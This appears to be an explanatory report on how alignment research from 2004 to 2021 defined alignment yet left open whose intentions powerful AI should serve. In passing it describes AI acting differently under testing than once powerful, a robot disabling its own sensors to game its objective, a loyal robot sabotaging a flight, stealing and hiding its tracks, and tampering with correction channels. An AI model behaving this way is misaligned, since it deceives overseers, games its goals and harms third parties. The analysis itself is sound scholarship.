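# Why technical AI alignment research before 2022 left open whose intentions AI would serve

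## What alignment researchers meant by alignment, and the question they left open

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The field grew largely out of worries about future machines far more capable than humans. Between 2004 and 2021, its technical researchers came to describe success as a system trying to do what its operator wants. Most of them left open who the operator should be, and what should happen when the people affected by the system want different things.

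The omission matters in practice because a system that reliably carries out its operator's wishes will carry out bad ones too. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. This later argument doesn't settle whether researchers before 2022 failed to see a danger or reasonably started with the problem that seemed more urgent.

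### Three assistants

Suppose the owner of a small company asks her assistant to clear out the old accounts, meaning dormant customer accounts. The assistant thinks she means bookkeeping files and deletes ten years of tax records. He was trying to help but misunderstood her, so this is a failure of competence.

A second assistant understands the request and moves the money in the dormant accounts to himself. He is able to do what was asked but is trying to do something else, so this is a failure of alignment.

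Suppose an assistant is capable, honest with her employer and eager to please, and her employer is defrauding pensioners. She writes the letters and keeps the false accounts. Nothing has gone wrong between her and her employer, but her work harms the pensioners, and the more skilled and loyal she is, the more harm it does.

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gave the field its most quoted definition of alignment. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, used the example of a human assistant to separate alignment from competence. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned, because he is trying to do what the employer wants. Teaching him more about fruit would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano calls the employer H, who could be anybody, including the man with the pensioners.

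Economists call the employer in such stories the principal, meaning the person or group whose wishes someone else is employed to carry out. AI researchers often write "operator" for the same role. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its principal does not want. Christiano's stock example, in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, is a system that aims for a great many paperclips when humanity wants human flourishing. Misuse is harm done through a system that does what its principal wants, as with the bookkeeping for the fraud.

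In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a case that does not fit neatly into the usual categories of AI disaster. Those categories are misuse, if the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, if the AI wanted it and its makers did not; and accident, if nobody in power wanted it. In her example, Bob can buy an AI system that will rescue his struggling business. He suspects that if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years and leave a worthless future, but he buys it anyway. The takeover requires both AI systems with the wrong goals and people like Bob who knowingly choose them. Grace adds that letting Bob make the decision at all may have been an accident on the part of legislators or the technology's makers. I think this last remark is the most useful here because it concerns who gets to be a principal, which neither Bob's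 intentions nor the AI system's can settle.

Power concentration is the extreme form of the dishonest employer case. Here, one person or a small group uses obedient AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks, some of whom refuse orders, but a workforce of machines whose only goals were their principal's would not refuse.

A principal can also be a group, and then "what the principal wants" may have no clear meaning. Say the company has three owners. Ana ranks expanding first, selling second and carrying on as before last. Ben ranks selling first, carrying on second and expanding last. Chloe ranks carrying on first, expanding second and selling last. A majority prefers expanding to selling, a majority prefers selling to carrying on, and a majority prefers carrying on to expanding. If the owners vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the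 order of the votes picks the winner. Even a willing assistant cannot resolve this by learning more about the owners' preferences. Somebody has to choose a method of preference aggregation, which is a rule for turning many people's differing preferences into one choice.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, found two main kinds of proposal for aligning general AI systems with the values of many people. One borrows from social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies voting and similar rules. The other, suggested by Yudkowsky (2004) in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, relies on people's wishes converging if they knew more and reflected longer. But Gabriel and Ghazavi observed that alignment research had mostly dealt with a single human operator, partly because the technical problems were so large, and had paid less attention to how alignment could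 work for a whole society. Gabriel worked at the AI company DeepMind, so at least some people working in AI saw this gap at the time.

### Bostrom's two principal–agent problems

The disloyal assistant is a case of what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent whose interests may differ from hers and who knows things she does not. In a 2014 summary of the idea for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher gave the example of hiring someone to find you a house. The person you hire won't have to live in it, and you can't tell how many houses they looked at or how hard they bargained.

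LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that missing information is the underlying cause of the problem. In the economists' idealised model, a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that got even an agent with opposed interests to do what the principal wanted. But two parties with identical goals can still fail when one lacks information the other has, as in LaCroix's example of a game where the principal picks a number, the agent guesses it, and both are paid only if the guess is right.

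AI researchers saw the parallel with their own problem. A post on the Alignment Forum, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, treats both problems as the question of how to get agents to try to do what we want. It adopts the economists' measure of failure, "agency rents", which counts only the principal's losses from an agent's disloyalty. If an employer robs pensioners through a loyal assistant, the agency rents are zero, however much the pensioners lose. LaCroix makes a related point in a footnote, placing misuse outside the model as a harm that arises between a system's users and the people it affects.

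In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this framework to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. He asked how the sponsor of a project to build a superintelligence could ensure that it would pursue the sponsor's goals, and he found two agency problems in that question.

The first problem is between a project's sponsor and its developers. A government or a rich backer hires engineers, who may have aims of their own. Bostrom thought this problem was serious but familiar, and that ordinary remedies such as background checks and independent auditors could address it. The second, which he called the control problem, is between the people running the project and the AI itself. He thought ordinary remedies would fail here because an AI capable of strategy could behave well during testing and differently once it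 was powerful. Solving it would take new techniques, and technical alignment research was largely the search for them.

Both problems take the sponsor as given, and neither covers conflict between the sponsor and everybody else. Bostrom allowed that the sponsor might be anything from one individual to the whole of humanity, and the two problems have the same form whoever it is. Solving both for a dictator would get him what he wants. Even if the sponsor were humanity, someone would still have to work out what billions of people jointly want, which is Ana, Ben and Chloe's difficulty on a larger scale.

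Bostrom did discuss what goals a superintelligence ought to have, in a later chapter of the same book. In conference slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) listed three tasks that would improve the odds of a good outcome: solve intelligence, solve scalable control, and solve the AI governance problem. The sponsor's identity presumably falls under the governance problem. Listing the tasks separately made it natural for different people to take them on, and left it uncertain whether anyone would take on all of the governance task.

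In *Superintelligence 13*, a December 2014 discussion in an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, a political scientist commented on how often the other participants wrote "we", "us" and "our". The commenter objected that politics always includes a "them", and usually many sides with partly conflicting values. The complaint was mainly about rival states and agencies building AI carelessly and only partly about leaving the principal unnamed, but the word "we" did much to obscure that omission.

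Korinek and Balwit (2022) later named the missing part social alignment, which concerns a system's effects on larger groups. They distinguish it from direct alignment, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals. By 2026, LaCroix had included the missing part in his definition of the alignment problem. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026), a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently and still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of others, though it would count as aligned under the narrower definition common before 2022.

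### Who was involved, 2004 to 2021

The people and organisations that recur are few.

- 2004: Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), separated the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence from the choice of what it should do.
- 2014: Bostrom, who had founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, published *Superintelligence*.
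- 2016: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded a centre there to study machines that remain uncertain about human preferences and learn them from people.
- 2016: Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of them at Google or OpenAI, published a list of concrete safety problems in machine learning.
- 2018: the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI proposed ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, and Christiano published his definition.
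- 2020: Andrew Critch and David Krueger, two machine-learning researchers, published an agenda that distinguished one person instructing one AI system from many people instructing many.
- 2021: Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center.

This report stops at the end of 2021 because OpenAI brought language models trained on human feedback to a mass public during 2022. The principal of a capable AI system, until then hypothetical, was now a company with customers.

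### Four tests

Whether these researchers were setting priorities or missing something depends on four things that the record can, at least partly, show.

1. Did they see the question of whose intentions a powerful AI would serve?
2. Did they give reasons for deferring it?
3. Were the reasons sound on what was then known?
4. Did anyone else take the question up?

Researchers can be more or less aware of the question. A researcher can ask "whose values?" as a puzzle in moral philosophy and never consider that somebody might use an obedient AI to seize power, so evidence of one concern is weak evidence of the other. A paper's silence is also hard to interpret, because a paper about a game-playing program that exploits a scoring bug has no particular need to discuss dictatorship.

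Calling a topic out of scope doesn't count as a reason for leaving it out, but arguing that it can wait or that other people are better placed to handle it does. Statements from the time carry more weight than recollections, because anyone asked in 2025 why they skipped a problem in 2017 has had eight years to think of an answer. Whether a reason was sound depends on the evidence available when it was given. A reason can be good on the evidence of 2017 and still turn out wrong, so events after 2021 show more readily which reasons failed than which were foolish.

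Leaving the question open counts as prioritisation if researchers described the danger, argued that it could wait, and had decent grounds for the argument. How much it then matters whether others took up the question depends on what the argument was. If it was that deciding who should direct a superintelligence is premature while nobody can direct one, little was lost by leaving the question for a while. If it was that governance researchers would deal with the question, it matters a good deal whether they did.

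If researchers had overlooked the question of whose intentions AI would serve, their lists of the ways advanced AI could go badly would leave out a system that loyally serves a bad principal, or they would name "humanity" as the principal without noticing that humanity as a whole would not be giving the instructions. Colleagues' objections are useful evidence because a researcher who read an objection about this question and replied to it had not missed the question, though the reply may be poor.

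The remaining possibility is that people saw the question but neither technical nor governance researchers took it up. Technical researchers would have recognised it and left it to governance researchers, which was reasonable if governance researchers were working on it. Governance researchers would have worked on other things, such as races between states or the safety practices of companies, perhaps expecting technical researchers to supply an answer along with the technique. This could have happened without anyone being careless about their own subject. Distinguishing it from ordinary prioritisation requires looking at what governance researchers published as well as what technical researchers believed they were doing.

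The answers may also differ for Yudkowsky, Christiano and Critch, who disagreed about a great deal.

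## How definitions and research agendas set the question aside

The wording researchers chose at the time for their definitions and for the limits of their papers is the most direct record of what they saw. Seven texts from 2016 to 2021 show the range of approaches. In two, the researchers never ask who should direct an AI system. In four, they raise the question and leave it open, and in one they try to answer it.

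### Christiano's A and H

Christiano's 2018 definition has two variables, an AI system A and an operator H. A is aligned with H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The alignment problem is then to build powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators.

The word "trying" in Christiano's definition makes alignment a matter of motive. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* lists mistakes that an aligned assistant could still make, such as misreading an instruction, missing a side effect, or building a second AI that turns out not to be aligned. Christiano also specified that he meant the definition "de dicto" rather than "de re". An assistant who brings apples to an employer who prefers oranges is still trying to buy whatever the employer prefers, which satisfies the de dicto reading and is all that Christiano asked for. The de re reading would require him to be trying to buy oranges.

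An aligned system's aim is "whatever H wants", with H left unspecified, so whoever chooses H decides what the system does.

Christiano's own explanation makes this easy to miss. He described alignment as getting an AI to try to do the right thing, as opposed to working out which thing is right. Doing the right thing is much the same as doing what an employer wants if she is decent, but not if she defrauds pensioners. In that case, his definition requires the AI to try to do what she wants. Christiano presumably meant "right" by H's standards, since his examples concern H's taste in fruit and whether H would mind an interruption.

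Paul Christiano's 2018 post "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it is trying to do what H wants. Christiano wanted to separate alignment from problems like "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy", which he thought much less urgent. The post still discusses H's wants with some care, because "what H wants" has to be spelled out precisely enough to guide a machine, and he found that phrase even more troublesome than "trying". It doesn't address who H should be or what to do when there are two operators.

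Christiano used the letter H for the operator without specifying who that was, much as a mathematician writes "let x be a number." We can't tell from this whether he had thought about what a bad operator would do, since a short post about terminology wouldn't be expected to discuss political power.

Christiano had originally used "alignment" more broadly. He explained in a postscript that he had first called his narrower problem "the AI control problem", after Bostrom, and had kept "the alignment problem" for understanding how to build AI systems that share human preferences and values, including efforts to clarify those values. He switched in 2017 after a discussion with people at MIRI, one of whom objected to the word "control". The two terms differ slightly in meaning, because locking an AI in a secure box controls it but doesn't align it. Christiano said he had no strong view on which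 problem should be called "alignment", only that his narrower one needed its own name. Researchers later called it intent alignment. Others kept using "alignment" more broadly, and the cryptographer Wei Dai soon objected that the narrow usage made whatever it left out look unimportant.

### From humanity to the operator

The newer usage replaced the word "human" with a letter. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal made humanity as a whole the principal, and Christiano's phrase before 2017 referred to human preferences. In the technical papers of the next few years, the principal became smaller and vaguer, described as a designer, an operator, a user or simply "a human".

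*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, described an accident as a case where a human designer had some objective in mind and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or disable its own vision so that it no longer finds any messes. Each failure is a gap between what the robot does and what the designer had in mind, and the definition doesn't address whether the designer's objective was decent.

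Amodei and colleagues observed that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes, and that designers would really like a system that understands everyone around it and avoids harming their interests. But this assumes that the designer would rather not hurt anyone. A designer who didn't care about other people's property would have no reason to treat damage to it as a problem.

Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists related problems that it considers urgent and promising, including privacy, fairness, policy and "abuse", meaning the use of machine learning to attack or harm people. A footnote gives the example of a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. The paper therefore recognizes the danger of a system that loyally serves someone with bad aims, but its example is a small-scale criminal. In its cleaning-robot examples the designer's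 aims are always harmless, and it leaves abuse to other researchers. A company or government with bad aims would be both designer and abuser, and would not fit clearly into either part of the paper.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) does not discuss who should direct very powerful AI, but little can be inferred from that. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided superintelligence because they thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and they wanted problems that people could run experiments on at the time.

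Replacing humanity with a smaller principal, H, was in some ways an improvement. Someone who writes about aligning AI with "human values" can go a long time without noticing that humans disagree, whereas someone who reads a definition with an H in it is likely to ask who H is. The smaller principal also fitted the experiments better, since those ran on feedback from particular people rather than from humanity as a whole. The drawback was that a researcher could now finish a piece of work without deciding who H was, and publish a technique that anybody could use.

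The change was never complete, and some of the most prominent writing after 2018 still centred on human preferences or human values. Researchers who took this approach had to deal with disagreement among humans more directly than those who wrote about a single user.

### Out of scope, despite its importance

DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defined the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Alignment in this sense depends on the agent's behaviour, whereas in Christiano's definition it depends on the agent's motive. A well-meaning assistant who deletes ten years of tax records would therefore count as aligned under Christiano's definition but not under DeepMind's.

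The proposed method has two parts. First, a separate program, the reward model, learns from the user's feedback on what the agent does to predict how she would judge other outcomes. Second, the agent learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. When a task is too complex for the user to judge, agents she trained earlier in the same way help her evaluate the results. This adds more and more systems between the user and the final agent, but her intentions remain the standard at every step.

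After setting out their method and its assumptions, Leike and colleagues added a paragraph headed "Disclaimer", which listed questions they were leaving out under the label "preference payload". These included whose preferences the agent should follow, how to combine and trade off the preferences of different users, and when the agent should disobey. They set these questions aside "despite their obvious importance" and considered only one agent and one user. The word "payload" suggests that someone else can change the preferences without redesigning the method, much as a rocket's cargo can be changed without redesigning the rocket, and they claimed roughly this for their method.

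These authors clearly saw the question and thought its importance needed no argument. But the only reason they gave for leaving it out was that it fell outside the scope they had set, and they didn't name any field or institution that ought to take it up. The disclaimer has three citations, two on combining preferences and one on disobedience.

Two of their three concerns are about fairness among users, which is Ana, Ben and Chloe's problem. Only the third, disobedience, bears on the employer who defrauds pensioners, and even that could mean only overruling a user who is mistaken about her own interests. The disclaimer omits the risk that a successful method would give a bad user a more effective agent.

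David Krueger, then an intern at DeepMind, co-wrote the disclaimer. Two years later he and Critch published their agenda about many people instructing many AI systems, a subject the disclaimer had excluded.

Jan Leike repeated the disclaimer publicly in *Scalable agent alignment* (Leike, 2019), his slides for a conference on beneficial AI. Right after defining the problem, he devoted a slide to questions about the preference payload. On the next slide, he repeated the questions and added that they were important, but that he wouldn't discuss them in the talk and would consider only the technical problem of aligning one agent to one user. He might have done this out of candour or to keep the question period on topic, but either way he expected the audience to think of these questions.

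In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), from the same laboratory, discussed systems that act only by producing text. They adapted the 2018 definition by replacing "the user" with "a human", then asked which human. The target of alignment could be an individual, a group, a company, a country or all of humanity, and they called the choice among these a normative question, meaning one about what ought to be the case.

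They also asked which aspect of the target should count. An assistant could follow someone's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their past choices reveal, or the preferences they would have if they were better informed. It could also serve their actual well-being or follow the values of their society. Iason Gabriel, a co-author, had suggested in his own 2020 paper that societal values might be the most suitable target, and had questioned whether technical work can proceed separately from such choices.

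Kenton and colleagues reported his doubt but went ahead separately. They took up what they called the simplest case, a single human, and argued that even this is hard because a capable system may exploit loopholes in the objective people give it or tamper with the channel through which they correct it. This comes closer to a reason for starting with that case than anything in the 2018 disclaimer, though they didn't develop it into an argument for postponing the others.

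Two pages later, the paper includes misuse in a list of important issues outside its focus. Its examples are people using language systems to spread disinformation or to write job applications that defraud employers. The paper also warns that attempts to make a system's language more ethical involve value judgments, which could be illegitimate without an appropriate process behind them. It doesn't connect this list to its earlier list of possible alignment targets, which includes a company or country. Yet that company or country might also be the malicious user, and then aligning the system with it would be the whole problem.

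### Loyal machines with bad owners

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) started from the principle that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which it is initially uncertain about and learns from human behaviour. He saw at once that this raises the question of how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. He wrote that it seemed reasonable to treat everyone equally for the time being, and promised to return to the question.

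He did so in a chapter called "Complications: Us". Until then, his examples had mostly involved one woman, Harriet, and her robot, Robbie. He admitted that it was tempting to treat the pair as a model for the whole human race and its machines, but he wrote that "the human race is not a single, rational entity." He then considered the simplest solution, a robot that pays attention only to its owner, which he called loyal AI. This is more or less what Christiano's definition describes if H is Harriet.

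In Russell's example, Harriet has forgotten that her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, so her loyal robot, Robbie, arranges a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie will avoid schemes like this, because she wouldn't want them. If she doesn't care, he might also steal from online bank accounts for her. Making Harriet legally liable for Robbie's actions won't help, because he will take care that nobody finds out. Stricter laws won't help either, because he will find legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense faster than legislators can ban them. In the worst case, Harriet is sadistic, and Robbie would look for ways to hurt people and then tell her about it so that she could enjoy it.

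Russell concluded that it is hard to make loyal AI work unless the machine also considers everyone else's preferences. He turned to utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone affected, and to the suggestion that each person's preferences should get equal weight. He acknowledged that AI would need ideas from economics, political theory and moral philosophy, that work on combining them had barely started, and that he hadn't read most of the relevant literature.

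Russell saw a problem with this answer in the same book. Nobody would pay for a robot that went off to help strangers whenever they needed it more, so he allowed Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she had paid. Robin Hanson (2020), in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, pointed out that any extra weight on Harriet could again lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. Hanson, an economist, was less worried about loyal robots. He argued that if nearly everyone had one, other people's robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. That may hold when ownership is widespread, but it is much less reassuring if one person owns most of the robots.

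Russell's discussion of bad owners also stays mostly at the scale of the household. The villains at the start of his last chapter evade the safeguards and unleash machines that nobody can control, so they cause misalignment rather than gain power from obedient machines. A few pages later, he lists the governments and corporations with the most power over AI and offers as common ground that, despite their differences, they all want to keep control of their systems. But to someone worried about power concentration, a few governments and companies in firm control of very capable machines is the danger. A principle that machines should serve everyone equally also doesn't explain why their owners would agree to build them that way.

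The other text came from Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had recently founded. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness covers people other than the user. An assistant that helps its user build a bomb therefore fails the definition even though it is helpful to him, and so would the assistant who kept the false accounts for the pension fraud.

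In an appendix, the authors defined alignment more generally as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank possible outcomes. They listed questions this definition leaves open, including which agents an AI should be aligned to, "users, developers, humanity, etc.", and how to combine their rankings. They hoped that progress wouldn't depend on settling these questions for certain, but stated them because anyone who trains a system may have to make choices that favor some answers over others. They went further than Leike or Kenton on conflict between people, arguing that any two humans have at least some clashing desires, so a single AI very probably can't be fully aligned with both. Choosing whom the assistant serves therefore also means serving other people less well.

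Of the seven texts, the paper by Askell and colleagues has the clearest statement that successful alignment research could itself help an oppressor. Discussing the wider effects of their work, they wrote that their main concern was that progress in alignment doesn't depend on any particular choice of values. Efficient techniques could therefore produce highly capable systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression. They could imagine somebody twisting even "helpful, honest and harmless" to Orwellian ends.

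They answered that the people and organisations who deploy AI need to take responsibility for its behaviour. This makes sense for a company that releases a chatbot, but not for the censorship case they had just described, where the deployer is the censor.

The researchers ran their experiments without first settling whom the assistant should serve, a question they left open in the appendix. They got the assistant to behave well mainly by giving it a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations, which two team members had written without much planning. Hired workers compared its replies. To teach other models which of two texts people prefer, the team used the popularity of answers on Stack Exchange, upvotes from Reddit forums the team had picked for quality, and Wikipedia edits that somebody had reversed as vandalism. All these people had some say in what the models learned to favor, so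 the choice of training data settled the question for the time being. None of them had been chosen to speak for anyone else, and the researchers acknowledged that the choice of who provides feedback has broad implications.

### The seven texts compared

| Text | Year | Who the principal is | Do the authors ask whose intentions should count? | Where they send the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | The system's designer | No, though they list misuse separately as "abuse" | Misuse goes to other researchers |
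| *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* | April 2018 | An operator, H | No | Nowhere |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018 | A single user | Yes, as the "preference payload" | Outside the paper, with three citations |
| Leike | 2019 | One user | Yes, on a slide of its own | Outside the talk |
| Russell | 2019 | All humans | Yes, at length | He proposes equal weight for everyone, and looks to economics, political theory and moral philosophy |
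| Kenton and colleagues | 2021 | One human, as the simplest case | Yes, with targets from an individual to all humanity | Normative work, chiefly Gabriel's |
| Askell and colleagues | 2021 | Users, within limits that protect others | Yes, in an appendix | Gabriel's 2020 paper, and whoever deploys the system |

The two texts that don't raise the question are the two earliest, and everything in the table after April 2018 raises it in some form. This isn't enough to show a trend across the field, because these are prominent texts by a small and overlapping group. Leike's slides repeat his paper, Tom Everitt co-wrote both DeepMind papers, and Dario Amodei contributed to both the 2016 list and the 2021 Anthropic paper. Still, anyone who followed alignment research closely between 2019 and 2021 would have had trouble avoiding the question.

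The last column contains much less than the one before it. Authors writing after 2018 agree that the question matters, but hardly any of them name people whose job is to answer it. Russell names whole disciplines and says the work has barely begun. The two papers from 2021, by different companies, both refer the reader to the same article by Gabriel. He was a credible philosopher who worked alongside the engineers at DeepMind, but one article is not much to rely on for deciding who should direct the most powerful machines anyone might build.

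The authors who raised the question also meant different things by it. In the DeepMind texts, it is mainly about how to choose and combine preferences, and misuse is either missing or listed separately. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed misuse but did not mention whose preferences should count. Russell and the Anthropic authors connected the two and asked what happens when a machine faithfully serves somebody who means harm.

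### A relation with one end missing

The ambiguity persisted after this period. In *Position*, a conference paper on competing meanings of "AI alignment", Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) begin by noting that "aligned" describes a relation between two things, so any definition has to specify both what must match and what it must match. They trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work from around 2016 on the risks of highly advanced AI, and describe how later researchers used it for other purposes.

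Jha and colleagues find that researchers use "alignment" for three different ideals. For some, the ideal is task reliability, meaning that an AI reliably carries out the tasks it is given, judged by what its developers intend. Under social judiciousness, the standard lies outside the company, and a system fails if its use creates or worsens an undesirable trend in society. Takeover avoidance concerns much more powerful future systems, which should not end up pursuing their own goals against human interests.

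Suppose a large company decides what values its chatbot should have, and the training works perfectly. This is a success by the standard of task reliability, but someone who thinks such values should come out of a democratic process can call the chatbot misaligned, even while agreeing on every technical fact about it. Jha and colleagues argue that the many meanings of "alignment" hide such disagreements about values behind definitions that look purely technical. They also note that people who worry about powerful actors using AI for their own ends don't always describe this as an alignment problem, which fits with Amodei and Kenton listing misuse separately.

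This later analysis of the word can't show what anybody was thinking in 2018, but it shows, partly by example, how easily the second half of the relation is overlooked. When Jha and colleagues explain task reliability, they refer first to tasks that users set, then to what "we" want, and a few paragraphs later to what developers intend. Users and developers want different things whenever someone asks a chatbot for something its maker forbids. Under the paper's definition of takeover avoidance, an AI is misaligned if it works towards "undesirable effects in the real world", but the definition doesn't specify who has to find them undesirable. A dictator and his subjects would therefore disagree about whether an AI that helped him stay in power permanently was aligned.

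## The reasons given for deferring the question

Most alignment definitions and research agendas from before 2022 put the question of whose intentions AI would serve out of scope without arguing that it could wait. Two researchers did argue that it could, Yudkowsky at length in 2004 and Christiano in scattered remarks between 2018 and 2021. Their arguments make a decent case for solving alignment first, but a much weaker one for leaving the other question alone in the meantime.

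### Ruin, whoever builds it

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky split the work of building a safe superintelligence into three problems: keeping an AI's goal stable while the AI rewrites its own code, choosing something good for it to do, and finding a way to specify goals that doesn't wipe out humanity by default. Yudkowsky thought the last was the hardest. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, because those satisfy the goal it actually learned.

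People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. This is the same failure as in the smiley-face example, and it would kill the terrorists along with everybody else. He wrote that he would worry about terrorists once he had finished worrying about brilliant, well-meaning university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, who were far more likely to build an AI first.

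His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Without a solution to the technical problem, a superintelligence destroys everyone, whatever its builders wanted.
2. Nobody has a solution yet.
3. The people most likely to build a superintelligence first mean well.
4. So the builders' politics make no difference for now, and time spent arguing about them is time lost to the technical problem.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. If a badly aligned AI is deadly as soon as it is capable enough to matter, its owner's aims are irrelevant. But an AI might be badly aligned and still useful to its owner for years. Christiano expected something like this in a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, where he compared such systems to employees who care only about their next performance review. These employees do a lot of good work to get a good review, and their employer can correct many of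 their lapses by judging them over longer periods. If AI systems behave similarly, an owner with bad intentions would profit from them for years before anything went terribly wrong, and those intentions would matter throughout.

Even if the first premise holds, the argument applies only until somebody solves the technical problem. Yudkowsky knew this. He compared people who argue about an AI's goals to café revolutionaries drafting constitutions for a government they will never run, but he added that most successful revolutions wreak havoc because they fail at being nice. He wrote that a project could fail just as easily at the last step as at the first, and that failures at the last step are rare only because few projects get that far.

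Yudkowsky also considered the case where the terrorists do solve the technical problem. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men, but he supposed that people who had avoided every technical trap must be unusually careful and afraid of being wrong. As a thought experiment, one of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he didn't ruin the future of Islam. "Follow the Qur'an" is no use, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that would rescue him from deep mistakes he can't see, and that he would want them to follow too. Yudkowsky thought they would settle on something like his own proposal, in which the AI works out what everyone would want on reflection.

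The story depends on the terrorists sincerely wanting to know whether they are mistaken. Yudkowsky supposed this because he thought people careless enough to make foolish choices about an AI's morality would usually be careless enough to botch the engineering too. That may be true of fools, but it is less convincing about someone selfish and careful. His own example is Dennis, who thinks he should own the world outright. Yudkowsky removes all the projects run by people like Dennis before asking whether the remaining AI projects would have anything to fight over. He doesn't explain who would remove them, and they are the projects that people worried about power concentration have in mind.

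The link between skill and caution also holds only for the people who invent a technique. Others can steal it, buy it or order their employees to hand it over. Yudkowsky compared the technical problem to explaining a Boeing 747 and the choice of goals to explaining why you want to fly to London. The September 2001 hijackers chose where to fly airliners that they could not have built.

### An AI that answers to everyone

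Yudkowsky chose all of humanity as the principal in his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He introduced the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. A helper who gives him box A respects his decision, but one who gives him box B respects his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew what the helper knows.

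A CEV machine would do this for everyone at once and go much further. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer, were more like the people they hope to be, and had developed in these ways together. It would then act where those wishes agree. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a vague preference held by 60 percent, because Yudkowsky didn't intend a simple majority vote. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about.

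The machine should mostly not interfere where people's improved wishes still conflict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a website that explains alignment ideas, gives the example of pizza toppings. People may never agree about them, so the AI shouldn't interfere with what people eat, but it should prevent people from being turned into paperclips because nearly everybody would want to avoid that. If the company owners Ana, Ben and Chloe still disagreed after that reflection, a CEV machine would presumably stop anyone from burning down the office and let the owners settle the rest.

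Yudkowsky expected more agreement than present politics suggests, partly because some disputes rest on factual mistakes that better information would remove. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. He knew this guess about human psychology could be wrong. He described a case where only a fifth of humanity turns out to be nice and the other four-fifths vote to disenfranchise them. He called this a real possibility but refused to add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome would be taking over the world themselves.

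Yudkowsky thought the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anybody else. They could switch off a running CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) but not steer it. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. These rules against capture by insiders show that he took the danger seriously in 2004, but he had only the professional ethics of the people they were supposed to restrain to enforce them.

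### Leaving nobody a reason to fight

CEV was also meant to prevent fights over who controls an AI project. If an AI's goals favour some people, everyone else has a reason to fight for control, and a rule that counts everybody equally is meant to remove that reason. Dennis would still prefer to own the world, but he can't expect anyone else to support a rule that names him. As a test, Yudkowsky said he would delete an adviser's own name from any advice about the AI's goals before looking at it. He concluded that the people running careful projects would probably find they didn't know whether they had anything to fight over, and could agree not to care.

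He then discouraged people from discussing where the rule would lead. On SL4, a mailing list his readers used, people had to donate to the Singularity Institute before they could argue about what CEV would choose or what kind of world it would create. A donation of $10 allowed 48 hours of argument, $50 allowed a month, and $200 allowed a year. A donor who gave $1,000 could argue until the Singularity, the expected arrival of superintelligence. Members could still point out problems or discuss the technical side for free, but he warned that he would notice and charge for any speculation disguised as a problem.

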